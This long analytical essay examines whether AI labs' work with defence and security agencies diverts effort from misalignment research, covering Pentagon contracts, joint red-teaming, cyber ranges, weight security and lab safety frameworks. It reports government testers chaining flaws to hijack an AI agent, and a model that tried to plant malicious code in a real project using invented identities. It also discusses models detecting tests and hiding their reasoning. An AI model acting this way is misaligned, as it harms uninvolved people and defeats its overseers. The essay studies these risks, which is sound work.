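OpenAI reached its agreement while Anthropic was losing its own. OpenAI announced that the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The published wording is looser. It allows "all lawful purposes" and rules out independent control of weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Biddle concludes that the deal permits whatever the government considers legal.

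OpenAI replies that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. It also says that a cloud-only model could not power a fully autonomous weapon. On 2 March it announced an extra clause against deliberate surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

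One sentence in this contract is more relevant to misalignment than anything in the readable parts of the 2025 deals. It cites a 2023 Pentagon directive that requires rigorous testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, under realistic conditions, to ensure that it performs "as intended". Such tests could expose a model that had learned the wrong aim, unless it detected that it was being tested. NSPM-11 gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive, so OpenAI's claim that the contract preserves the older standards may matter for testing as well as for permitted uses.

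In July OpenAI published general principles for its national security work. The company says that research and safety staff helped draft them, along with an outside expert, David Kris (OpenAI). The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, and uses that evade the law or official oversight. They do not rule out offensive military operations or help choosing targets.

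People do not have to approve each action a weapon takes. They may instead decide in advance what type of target it can attack, where and for how long. The system would make some choices by itself within those limits, so safety would depend heavily on whether it had learned the aims its designers intended.

The principles deal with part of this problem by covering practical concerns about loss of control. Under them, AI must be reliable enough for its purpose, and OpenAI should help its partners build tools that let people intervene in a system or switch it off. OpenAI also warns that human reviewers may simply defer to a model or fail to understand what it is doing. Yet the word "misalignment" appears only once, where it means a disagreement between OpenAI and a government partner. The technical safeguards listed are audit logs, classifiers that detect misuse, and AI tools for oversight.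 OpenAI's *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) describes an initiative the company started in August to help democratic oversight bodies understand how governments use AI.

### What these terms reward

The clearest incentive these documents give labs is to avoid restricting the customer. A lab can do as much misalignment research as it likes and still sell to the Pentagon, as long as it accepts "all lawful uses". Anthropic lost its Pentagon business because of two lines in a usage policy, and could have kept that business and its research by deleting them. This counts against the simplest version of the crowding-out argument, in which the military pays labs to abandon one subject for another.

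The terms create extra work around the military product, such as correcting mistaken refusals, adapting models and supporting engineers in the field. Safety staff who do this work have less time for other problems. Some of the work could still help with misalignment, especially audit logs and tools for switching a system off. The published documents don't show how many people any lab has assigned to these tasks.

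The larger effect may be on what a lab can do when it finds misalignment. If its researchers discovered that a model sometimes ignores limits on where it may search for information, a usage policy like Anthropic's would let the lab prohibit surveillance work until it had fixed the fault. Under an "all lawful uses" clause, the lab could warn the Pentagon, supply a better model or try to end the contract, but it could not prohibit surveillance alone. Officials would decide whether to keep using the model for that work, and they may know the mission better than the lab does but usually know less about the model.

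## What labs and security agencies study together

The Pentagon's published contracts deal mostly with products. Publicly known joint research mainly involves other bodies, such as the US National Nuclear Security Administration, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Most of this research concerns misuse. The agencies may have steered the labs towards that subject, or they may have more to offer on it than on misalignment.

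### A classifier for nuclear questions

In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the nuclear stockpile. A private company can't easily judge whether its model can give dangerous information about building a nuclear bomb, because the facts needed to check its answers are secret. NNSA staff spent a year testing Claude in a secure environment, then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish conversations about developing weapons from those about reactors, medicine or policy. Anthropic says the agency wrote the list at a classification level that let the company's staff use it.

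Anthropic turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or harmless. The partners couldn't test it on their best material, because the NNSA's was classified and Anthropic's consisted of customers' private conversations. Instead, they used artificial prompts (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*), and the NNSA checked the classifier's labels. The classifier caught 94.8% of the questions about nuclear weapons, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly.

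Those figures also show how the test was made up. The only errors were missed weapons questions, so if p is the share of prompts that were concerning,

p × (1 − 0.948) = 1 − 0.962, which gives p ≈ 0.73

About 220 of the 300 prompts were concerning and 80 were harmless. None of the harmless prompts set off a false alarm, but with only 80 of them, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 4%, at 95% confidence. This matters because almost all real conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. If 10 in every 100,000 were dangerous, a false alarm rate of 1% would produce about 1,000 false alarms for nine or ten real cases.

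The classifier produced false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a portion of Claude's traffic. Events in the Middle East had led people to ask about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of their conversations. Another tool, which summarises flagged conversations in groups, correctly identified these as discussion of the news. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who hadn't known it was running.

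Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams built the classifier, so there is no sign that the project took researchers away from work on misalignment. But the project grew out of a relationship that was also about selling to the government. The company and the NNSA had spent more than a year looking for ways to deploy Claude safely in top secret settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025).

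### Government attacks on the labs' safeguards

In 2025 CAISI and UK AISI spent months trying to defeat the safeguards of OpenAI and Anthropic, with the companies' help. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two projects. In one, CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, in July. CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker. But when it combined them with a way of hijacking the agent, it could take over the computer session about half the time and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

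The other project concerned biological weapons. From May to August, UK AISI looked for general methods of getting forbidden help from ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave the testers unreleased safeguards, models with some protections removed, and the written reasoning of the AI monitors that check for abuse. It also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports, OpenAI made fixes, and testing resumed. By the end, UK AISI thought that the safeguards were substantially stronger and that anyone developing a new attack would probably trigger enough warnings to get banned.

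Both governments' testers also attacked the classifiers that protected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that one of their methods worked so broadly that the company redesigned its safeguards instead of just fixing the vulnerability. The teams were in contact every day at critical times.

The two companies published their accounts on the same day in September 2025, and NIST credited CAISI's research with the improvements. Each company chose which findings to describe, but both acknowledged serious weaknesses. CyberScoop noted that some experts suspected both governments of giving technical safety less priority to compete with China, and took the joint tests as a sign that some safety work was continuing.

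Every weakness that OpenAI and Anthropic described requires an attacker to exploit it, and none involves a model acting against its user unprompted. The testers had much of the access needed to look for this behavior, too. For example, a researcher who can read a monitor's reasoning could also check whether the monitor notices a model deceiving its operators.

### UK AISI's cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attacks. UK AISI uses ranges to measure whether a model can carry out an entire break-in by itself. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps to complete, and another, "Cooling Tower", imitates an industrial control system. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model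 to complete one of the institute's ranges, which UK AISI took as a sign that the advance was not limited to one company's models (Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*).

Those ranges contained a weak path for models to find. UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with no deliberate way in. The security firm SpecterOps helped, and the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, reviewed the design. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports the results that the institute published on 1 December.

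| Range | Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 | | |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | | |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
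| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen in its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected Zero Energy to last much longer. UK AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results don't describe the public versions, because the institute's staff had turned off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was defending the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

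### When a hacking test revealed misalignment

Testers who watch a model work for hours on a cyber range can measure its skill and also see it do things nobody asked for. In the summer of 2026, UK AISI reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 cyber test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In one case, it tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no harm outside the test, according to *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026).

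UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off their cyber safeguards, and it said this setup didn't resemble commercial use. The model still deceived someone who had no part in the exercise. Anthropic attributed the episode to failures in security controls and the model's behaviour, paused some outside cyber tests and tightened its monitoring. In Anthropic's own later simulations, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in roughly 80% of runs, and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

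The company and the institute agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested. But XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. The cause could have been better training, or the models might have recognised that they were being tested. Telling these explanations apart is a central problem in misalignment research, and the lab and the security body came to it through a project on hacking. This is the best example in the joint work of misuse research also helping misalignment research, which could offset a shift of resources towards misuse.

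The example also shows the limits of relying on spillover. UK AISI staff noticed the behaviour because the model left visible traces, such as accounts and code. A model that deliberately did its assigned task slightly badly would leave no such traces, and testers would need an experiment designed to catch it. UK AISI does some work of this kind, including a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research.

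### RAND's security levels for model weights

Espionage is the other danger that labs and agencies have an obvious reason to work on together. The usual scale for measuring a lab's defenses comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which drew on interviews with 32 experts, including six government security specialists and 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies. The report lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins, and defines five security levels by the attackers a lab should be able to stop at each.

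| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Secure logins and a record of who has access |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that hinders staff from copying weights, and two independent layers of security |
| 4 | Most routine operations by leading state hackers | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and four layers |
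| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, protection fit for top secret material, and eight layers |

The hardware limit at level 4 relies on the weights being large. If they take up two terabytes and the hardware lets out one megabyte a second, a thief would need about 23 days to copy everything, which gives the lab time to notice. RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits would also slow down service for paying customers.

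Labs are not open about the security level they have reached. In *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker gives an estimate but warns that the level is "of course not publicly stated anywhere". In 2024, RAND judged that no one could then reach level 5, and expected that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first draft of requirements for that level. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* calls for a national effort to reach it.

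Intelligence agencies can tell labs about attacks that never became public. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the operations they knew of by well-resourced states had stayed secret. A lab that studied only published cases would therefore prepare for the wrong attacks. The experts disagreed about how much protection the highest security levels would provide. Some thought level 3 was enough against anyone, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

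A foreign company can also copy much of a model's ability by distillation, without stealing the weights. RAND recommends limiting how often a single account can use the model, but a rival can open many accounts. A lab sees only separate customers, but an intelligence agency may know that they work for the same organisation. This is presumably one reason NSPM-11 made distillation a subject for cooperation with the labs.

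Working with the government can also make an AI lab a more attractive target. Los Alamos, a U.S. nuclear weapons laboratory, runs OpenAI's reasoning models on its Venado supercomputer. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that a spy who breaks in to steal commercial AI secrets might now also find information related to nuclear weapons. It also warns that such partnerships give attackers more places to break in, since each new partner may have weaker security than the weapons laboratories. Some of an AI lab's extra security spending may therefore result directly from its government ties, even if no official asked for it.

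Another reason for stronger protection is that a model might copy itself elsewhere, a risk that multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration* lists alongside theft by a hostile state. But tight security could hinder misalignment research. Interpretability researchers work by looking inside a model, and some of RAND's experts wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights. RAND proposes a restricted interface that lets staff use the weights without being able to copy them, though it might not support every experiment.

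Protecting know-how could restrict researchers more than protecting model weights does. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some research insights can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. To prevent such leaks, a lab would have to limit what its researchers tell outsiders and perhaps each other.

### Britain's Alignment Project

In July 2025, five months after putting "Security" in its name, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project, a fund that pays outside researchers to work on misaligned AI. The fund is the clearest counterexample to the idea that security bodies pull labs away from misalignment. According to AISI's *Our priority research areas*, projects should either prevent AI systems from endangering "our collective security" even when they try to, or design systems that don't try. The wording is that of a security agency,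 but the subject is plainly misalignment, because the danger can come from the AI system itself, without an attacker.

The fund began with £15 million. The year before, Open Philanthropy, the field's largest charitable funder, had spent roughly $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Open Philanthropy is also Transformer's main backer. By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, several charities and bodies from Canada and Australia also contributed.

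More than 800 applicants from 42 countries competed for the first 60 grants, so fewer than 8% succeeded. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* describes three of the winners:

- LawZero, a non-profit organisation founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Both use ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
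- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI, including the question of what a system should remember or forget.
- The physicists Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose outcomes follow a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what a model will learn.

None of this research needs secret information, and much of it is unlike anything a security agency would buy. OpenAI's contribution went to independent researchers, and the company said the funding complemented its own alignment work. A tie to a government security body thus brought a lab's money into misalignment research, though we can't tell whether OpenAI would have spent it on the same subject anyway.

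The programme may not last beyond its first round of grants. The government promised another round for the summer of 2026, but the AI Security Institute now tells applicants in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely this year. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

### American research on tampered models

The United States has no public equivalent run by a security agency. The nearest is TrojAI, an older and narrower programme started in 2019 by IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies. TrojAI aims to detect hidden triggers that an attacker has planted in a trained model. Some of its methods could also help find misalignment, though a fault that arose in ordinary training may have no trigger to search for.

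The 2025 action plan's proposal for DARPA and NSPM-11's priority for steerability go further than TrojAI, but they are statements of intent and don't yet compare with the British grants. Classified American research on misalignment may also exist. It could help the agencies, but most of the labs' alignment researchers could not read it.

### Why joint work leans towards misuse

The table sorts the main joint projects by the danger they address.

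| Danger | Project | Partners | What they published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Nuclear classifier | Anthropic, NNSA, Energy Department laboratories | Accuracy and an outline of the method |
| Misuse | Safeguard tests | OpenAI, Anthropic, CAISI, UK AISI | Summaries by the companies |
| Misuse | Zero Energy | UK AISI, National Cyber Security Centre, SpecterOps, with OpenAI's models | A technical report |
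| Misuse, with findings on misalignment | Cyber tests of Mythos 5 and other models | UK AISI, with Anthropic's and other models | A count of unauthorised actions |
| Espionage | Security levels | RAND, with advice from lab and government staff | The full scale |
| Misalignment | Alignment Project | UK AISI, labs, charities, other governments | The list of grants |

This pattern would probably exist even if no lab had changed its priorities. The NNSA knows which facts would help someone build a nuclear weapon, and the National Cyber Security Centre knows how foreign hackers operate. A lab can't get that knowledge by hiring, so it has good reason to ask the agencies for help. The labs know more than the agencies about misalignment, and no secret body of research explains how a language model learns to deceive.

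The number of joint projects is a poor measure of how a lab divides its own effort. Suppose a lab has 100 people working on misuse and 100 on misalignment, and only ten of them, all working on misuse, collaborate with agencies. Every joint project would then concern misuse, even though the lab has equal numbers of people working on both subjects.

Special knowledge explains only part of what labs and agencies study together. CAISI's staff used their skill in cybersecurity and machine learning to break into ChatGPT Agent, and they used the agent itself to help find the flaws. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests they needed classified information. The same people could have spent July 2025 checking whether the agent would exceed its instructions without an attacker. Looking for ways an attacker could get in fit the mandate CAISI had received a month earlier. It also fit OpenAI's commercial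 interests, since customers won't trust an agent that strangers can take over.

Joint work also takes up lab staff's time. OpenAI's teams met UK AISI about once a week and built special versions of their systems for the testers. Most of this work took place in the months before two major launches, when time was short. The people involved seem to have been safeguard engineers, and neither company has reported moving alignment researchers to the project. The joint tests are therefore weak evidence that work with security agencies crowds out other safety work. The nuclear classifier is even weaker evidence, because much of that work could not have happened without the NNSA.

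### Britain and the United States

UK AISI has the resources to work on hacking and alignment at once. It has recruited more than 100 technical staff, some from senior positions at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its alignment team advises the Alignment Project's grant holders. The American centre's annual budget is less than a third of what the project gave out in its first round. Both bodies have security ties, so money and mandate explain the difference in their alignment funding better than those ties do.

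Britain's institute, however, depends on the labs for access to their models. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*). Later that month Anthropic turned down another test, and OpenAI was reportedly also going to withhold a new model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). OpenAI did let the institute test GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, about a week before its launch.

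Anthropic had limited Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations because of its capabilities in cybersecurity and biology. Ticong points out that this doesn't fully explain the refusal, because UK AISI had tested Mythos 5 under a similar restriction. The refusal came only weeks after the institute reported Mythos 5's unauthorised actions, but there is no public evidence that the two were connected. The refusal meant UK AISI could not check before release whether the new model would still invent identities to deceive a stranger.

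## What the labs' own research and safety frameworks cover

Only some of a lab's safety staff work on joint projects with agencies. The rest of the work appears in research papers and in safety frameworks, the policies in which companies say which dangers would make them add safeguards or hold back a model. The papers are mostly about how models behave and what happens inside them, while the frameworks are more specific about weapons and hacking.

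### What three labs published before the Pentagon contracts

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, counted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They read each paper's title and abstract, assigned it to the single category that fitted best, and used a language model to check their choices. They did not sort the categories by danger, so the last column below shows only one way to sort them.

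| Category | Papers | Danger it mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Misalignment |
| Mechanistic interpretability (translating a model's inner workings into human concepts) | 19 | Misalignment |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Both |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Both |
| Power-seeking | 3 | Misalignment |
| Honesty | 3 | Misalignment |
| Safety by design | 2 | Misalignment |
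| Unlearning (removing dangerous skills) | 2 | Misuse |
| Model organisms (models made to misbehave for study) | 1 | Misalignment |
| Safety among several AI systems | 0 | Both |
| Control of untrusted models | 0 | Misalignment |

On this sorting, 59 of the 80 papers, or 74%, concern misalignment. A stricter count, limited to papers that directly study deception, power-seeking or control, gives seven, or 9%. Most of the difference comes from papers on human feedback and interpretability, which also serve other purposes. Training on human feedback teaches a model to do what people intend, but also to refuse requests for help with crimes, and it makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. An interpretability tool might reveal that a model is deceiving its users, or that an intruder has planted a hidden trigger.

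Labs probably do more work on misuse than their published papers show. Delaney and colleagues point out that a lab has good reason to keep robustness research private, because attackers could use it to get around its safeguards. If government ties led a lab to do more of this work, a count of its papers might not show the increase.

Delaney and colleagues also asked which topics the companies had reason to study, considering their reputation, regulation and the usefulness of their products. They expected model organisms, safety by design and safety among several AI systems to stay neglected. Research on power-seeking also had little commercial appeal, since a model that is less persistent in pursuing goals may be less useful. That reason would apply equally to a lab with no defence customers.

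### Newer counts and how they sort papers

Company research on alignment was still growing just before the Pentagon awards. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 1,178 papers on safety and reliability that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. Of these, 383 had at least one company author. An OpenAI model sorted each paper into one of eight categories, with deception and power-seeking under alignment, and attacks on models and theft of weights under privacy and security. Alignment and testing grew most noticeably in the companies' research.

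Strauss and colleagues object to this emphasis because it neglects the harm that deployed products can already do, not because they want more work on misuse. They found that only about 4% of the companies' generative AI papers dealt with areas where such harm can occur, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. They attribute the neglect to commercial incentives and a tradition of research on existential risk.

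A larger count covers the whole field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that a language model found 2,328 safety papers among those accepted at three leading machine learning conferences since 2019. It then assigned each paper to one of 17 topics. Grouping those topics by danger gives this picture:

| Main concern | Topics included | Papers | Share |
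|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own behaviour | Interpretability, alignment training, scalable oversight, scheming, control, model organisms | 1,326 | 57% |
| Attackers and malicious users | Adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards, biological risk | 786 | 34% |
| Either | Dangerous-capability tests, monitoring, safety among several AI systems | 153 | 7% |
| Other | Theory, policy, forecasting, AI welfare | 63 | 3% |

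Only three of these papers were mainly about biological risk, which appears throughout the labs' frameworks. Researchers may be keeping such work secret, or they may publish it in biology journals. There were also few papers on control (nine) and model organisms (five), but much research on these topics appears on blogs and preprint servers rather than at conferences.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences. Between 2020 and 2025, interpretability's share fell from 56% to 33%, while the combined share of robustness, defence, capability control and threat modelling rose from 18% to 60%. Safety research as a whole was growing very fast, so although these shares appear to show a shift towards misuse, they also imply that the number of interpretability papers rose from roughly 20 a year to more than 400.

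The two conference counts also show different trends. In the LessWrong count, robustness to attacks was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The counts cover different conferences and use different definitions. Each includes only a few dozen safety papers from 2020, so classifying a few papers differently could reverse the apparent direction of change.

Even if Silva's trend is real, the labs' government ties can explain only a small part of it. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with full text available, only 150 had a link to a safety organisation, lab or funder on the LessWrong post's list. Most of the growth came from researchers elsewhere. They had no frontier models to sell to the Pentagon, although some universities take defence money.

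### Comparing labs with closer and looser defence ties

If defence ties reduced safety research in general, the labs with the closest ties should publish the least of it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) has the most recent figures. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from AI, counts each company's technical papers that could plausibly help prevent such risks. It excludes papers on factual errors and on improving models' capabilities.

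| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| xAI | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The figures don't fit the prediction. Anthropic's model was the first of its kind on the military's classified networks, and Anthropic published more safety papers than any other lab in 2025. xAI received a Pentagon award with the same ceiling as Anthropic's and published no safety papers that year, but it had published none before the award either. Google DeepMind published fewer safety papers in 2025 than in 2023, but the decline began before Google lifted its ban on weapons work. Strauss and colleagues found that DeepMind was publishing less generative AI research of every kind by 2024. They suggest this was because DeepMind wanted to keep results from competitors and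 had become more involved in building Google's Gemini products.

Anthropic's exclusion from Pentagon work at the end of February 2026 offers only a limited test of whether military ties reduce safety publishing. The company published about 1.7 safety papers a month in 2025 and 1.6 a month in the first five months of 2026, so there is no sign that losing a military customer freed its researchers to publish more. But two of those five months came before the exclusion, and many of the later papers must have reported work begun before it. Anthropic was also growing quickly, and the National Security Agency was reportedly still using its Mythos model.

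The comparison is weaker still because different people compiled the institute's list before and after the Pentagon awards, and they may have applied different standards. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, assembled the entries up to July 2025, and the institute's staff added the rest.

OpenAI went from publishing 0.75 papers a month in 2025 to one a month in early 2026, while its military business was expanding. That increase could easily be due to chance. If papers appeared at random and the average rate had stayed at 0.75 a month, OpenAI would still have published five or more in five months about one time in three.

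Labs rank differently by safety's share of their research than by their safety totals. For *How much of AI labs' research is safety?*, Finke used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 DeepMind papers published up to 2025. Safety's share was falling at Anthropic and rising at OpenAI. But Anthropic's total in the Future of Life Institute's count nearly tripled between 2023 and 2025, so its safety research may have grown while its other research grew faster.

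Readers pointed out that Finke's figures omit Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company posts much of its misalignment research. Another commenter noted that the labs publish little of the research that improves their main models, so outsiders cannot calculate what share of all the labs' research concerns safety.

None of these counts separates misuse from misalignment at each lab after July 2025, although that comparison would be the most direct evidence on crowding out. The labs' programmes for outside researchers suggest some of their interests. According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind has a research fund of $5 million to $15 million a year whose priorities include alignment, interpretability and better human oversight of advanced models. Anthropic's fellowship covers similar subjects, along with security and resistance to attacks. Misalignment is a large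 part of both programmes, but this may be only because outsiders can study it more easily than secret information about weapons.

In December 2025 DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole neural networks and towards methods that help with practical safety problems. The team publicly cited rapid progress in AI and the mixed record of its earlier approach as reasons for the change.

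### Which dangers trigger action in the frameworks

A safety framework usually sets thresholds, levels of ability or risk at which the company promises to act. For example, a lab might promise to add filters and stronger protection for the weights once a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon. Silva notes that the labs' frameworks converge on weapons of mass destruction, hacking and loss of control.

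The frameworks include less about what a company would do if it were losing control of a model. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria, many of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The researchers called the companies' measures against loss of control "vastly underdeveloped", and found that most frameworks described open research problems instead of specific safeguards. Most companies scored close to zero on looking for dangers outside the familiar categories.

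Stelling and colleagues graded written commitments, so a lab could do more or less than its score suggests. But the contrast makes sense, because a lab can respond to a model that passes a biological threshold by blocking certain questions and limiting who has access. There is no standard remedy for a model that the lab suspects is hiding its aims, so it is harder to promise one in advance.

Several companies have since expanded what they say about misalignment. The table gives the main provisions that the Future of Life Institute describes.

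| Company and framework | Provision on misalignment or loss of control | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "High" cyber rating requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use | Depends on hacking skill |
| xAI, August 2025 | Numerical thresholds for a few critical risks | No public plan for monitoring models used inside the company |
| Anthropic, version 3.0, 2026 | At a threshold for automated research, the company will record all critical AI development and have AI check the logs | Stricter internal controls are only recommendations to the industry |
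| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | A misalignment section covers the ability to do AI research, stealth and awareness of being tested | Stealth and awareness have only an early-warning threshold |
| Meta, version 2.0 | Loss of control is a separate danger with two scenarios | No binding commitment on self-copying and several other concerns |

OpenAI's provision is unusual because a test of hacking skill triggers protection against misalignment. The company reasons that a model skilled at hacking could succeed if it tried to steal its own weights or sabotage research. The suggested safeguards include a second AI that watches the first, human approval of actions, and logs that nobody can edit. OpenAI already uses a model to monitor the reasoning and actions of its internal coding agents. If a security agency pushed OpenAI to measure hacking skill more carefully, it could therefore also strengthen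 the company's defences against misalignment.

DeepMind and Meta added to their provisions on loss of control in the same period that they reversed their bans on military work. This suggests that a lab can seek defence customers without losing interest in that risk. But writing provisions takes fewer resources than doing research, and the new text does not show how many people work on the problem.

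The labs became less willing to promise that they would stop development or deployment. In its first framework, DeepMind said it "would put on hold" deployment or development if its safeguards were not ready. The second version said only that a response "may involve" a pause, and the latest versions contain no such commitment. Meta replaced "Stop" at its highest threshold with "Develop with Mitigations". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's index found similar retreats at Anthropic and OpenAI.

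These changes weakened protection against both misuse and misalignment, so they are poor evidence that labs prioritised one over the other. Competition is the more obvious cause. OpenAI, for instance, says it may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

System cards, labs' published reports on testing particular models, also cover more than misuse. OpenAI's now include tests of how well people can detect bad behaviour by reading a model's reasoning. In May 2026 the company disclosed that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of some released models during training, which can teach a model to hide what it is doing. OpenAI fixed the fault and found no clear evidence that it had made monitoring harder. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with solid tests for scheming, in which a model pretends to be aligned while pursuing other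 aims.

The institute's reviewers still thought the labs were better at testing for danger than at preparing to control very capable systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment. For existential safety, which includes plans for alignment and control, Anthropic and OpenAI received a D+ and DeepMind a D.

### The order of events at OpenAI

The labs focused on weapons and hacking well before the Pentagon awards of 2025. Anthropic's first framework, published in September 2023, tied stronger safeguards to the risk of catastrophic misuse and to early signs that a model could act autonomously. OpenAI's framework, published that December, tracked hacking, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy.

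The labs made this choice almost two years before the contracts, so the contracts can't have caused it. Governments might still have influenced it, because officials were already asking about these dangers in 2023. But President Biden's executive order that October gave labs as much reason to study loss of control as misuse.

OpenAI's Superalignment team is the best-known case of a lab cutting back a group devoted to misalignment. The company announced the team in July 2023. Its task was to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the team.

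Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote publicly that his team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not blame military work. OpenAI had dropped its general ban on military use a few months earlier, but its Pentagon award was still more than a year away.

The episode shows that competition for computing power can damage misalignment research even when no security agency is involved. It doesn't show that OpenAI abandoned the subject, since the company published 12 safety papers in 2024 and nine in 2025, and later funded outside alignment research through Britain's Alignment Project. But publications are a poor substitute for a large, protected share of computing power, and OpenAI has not said how much its alignment researchers now receive.

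### Other reasons to work on misuse

Labs would have several ordinary reasons to favor misuse tests even without a security customer. One is that these tests are easier to score. Silva found that 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements, which suit hacking tests better than experiments on a model's hidden aims.

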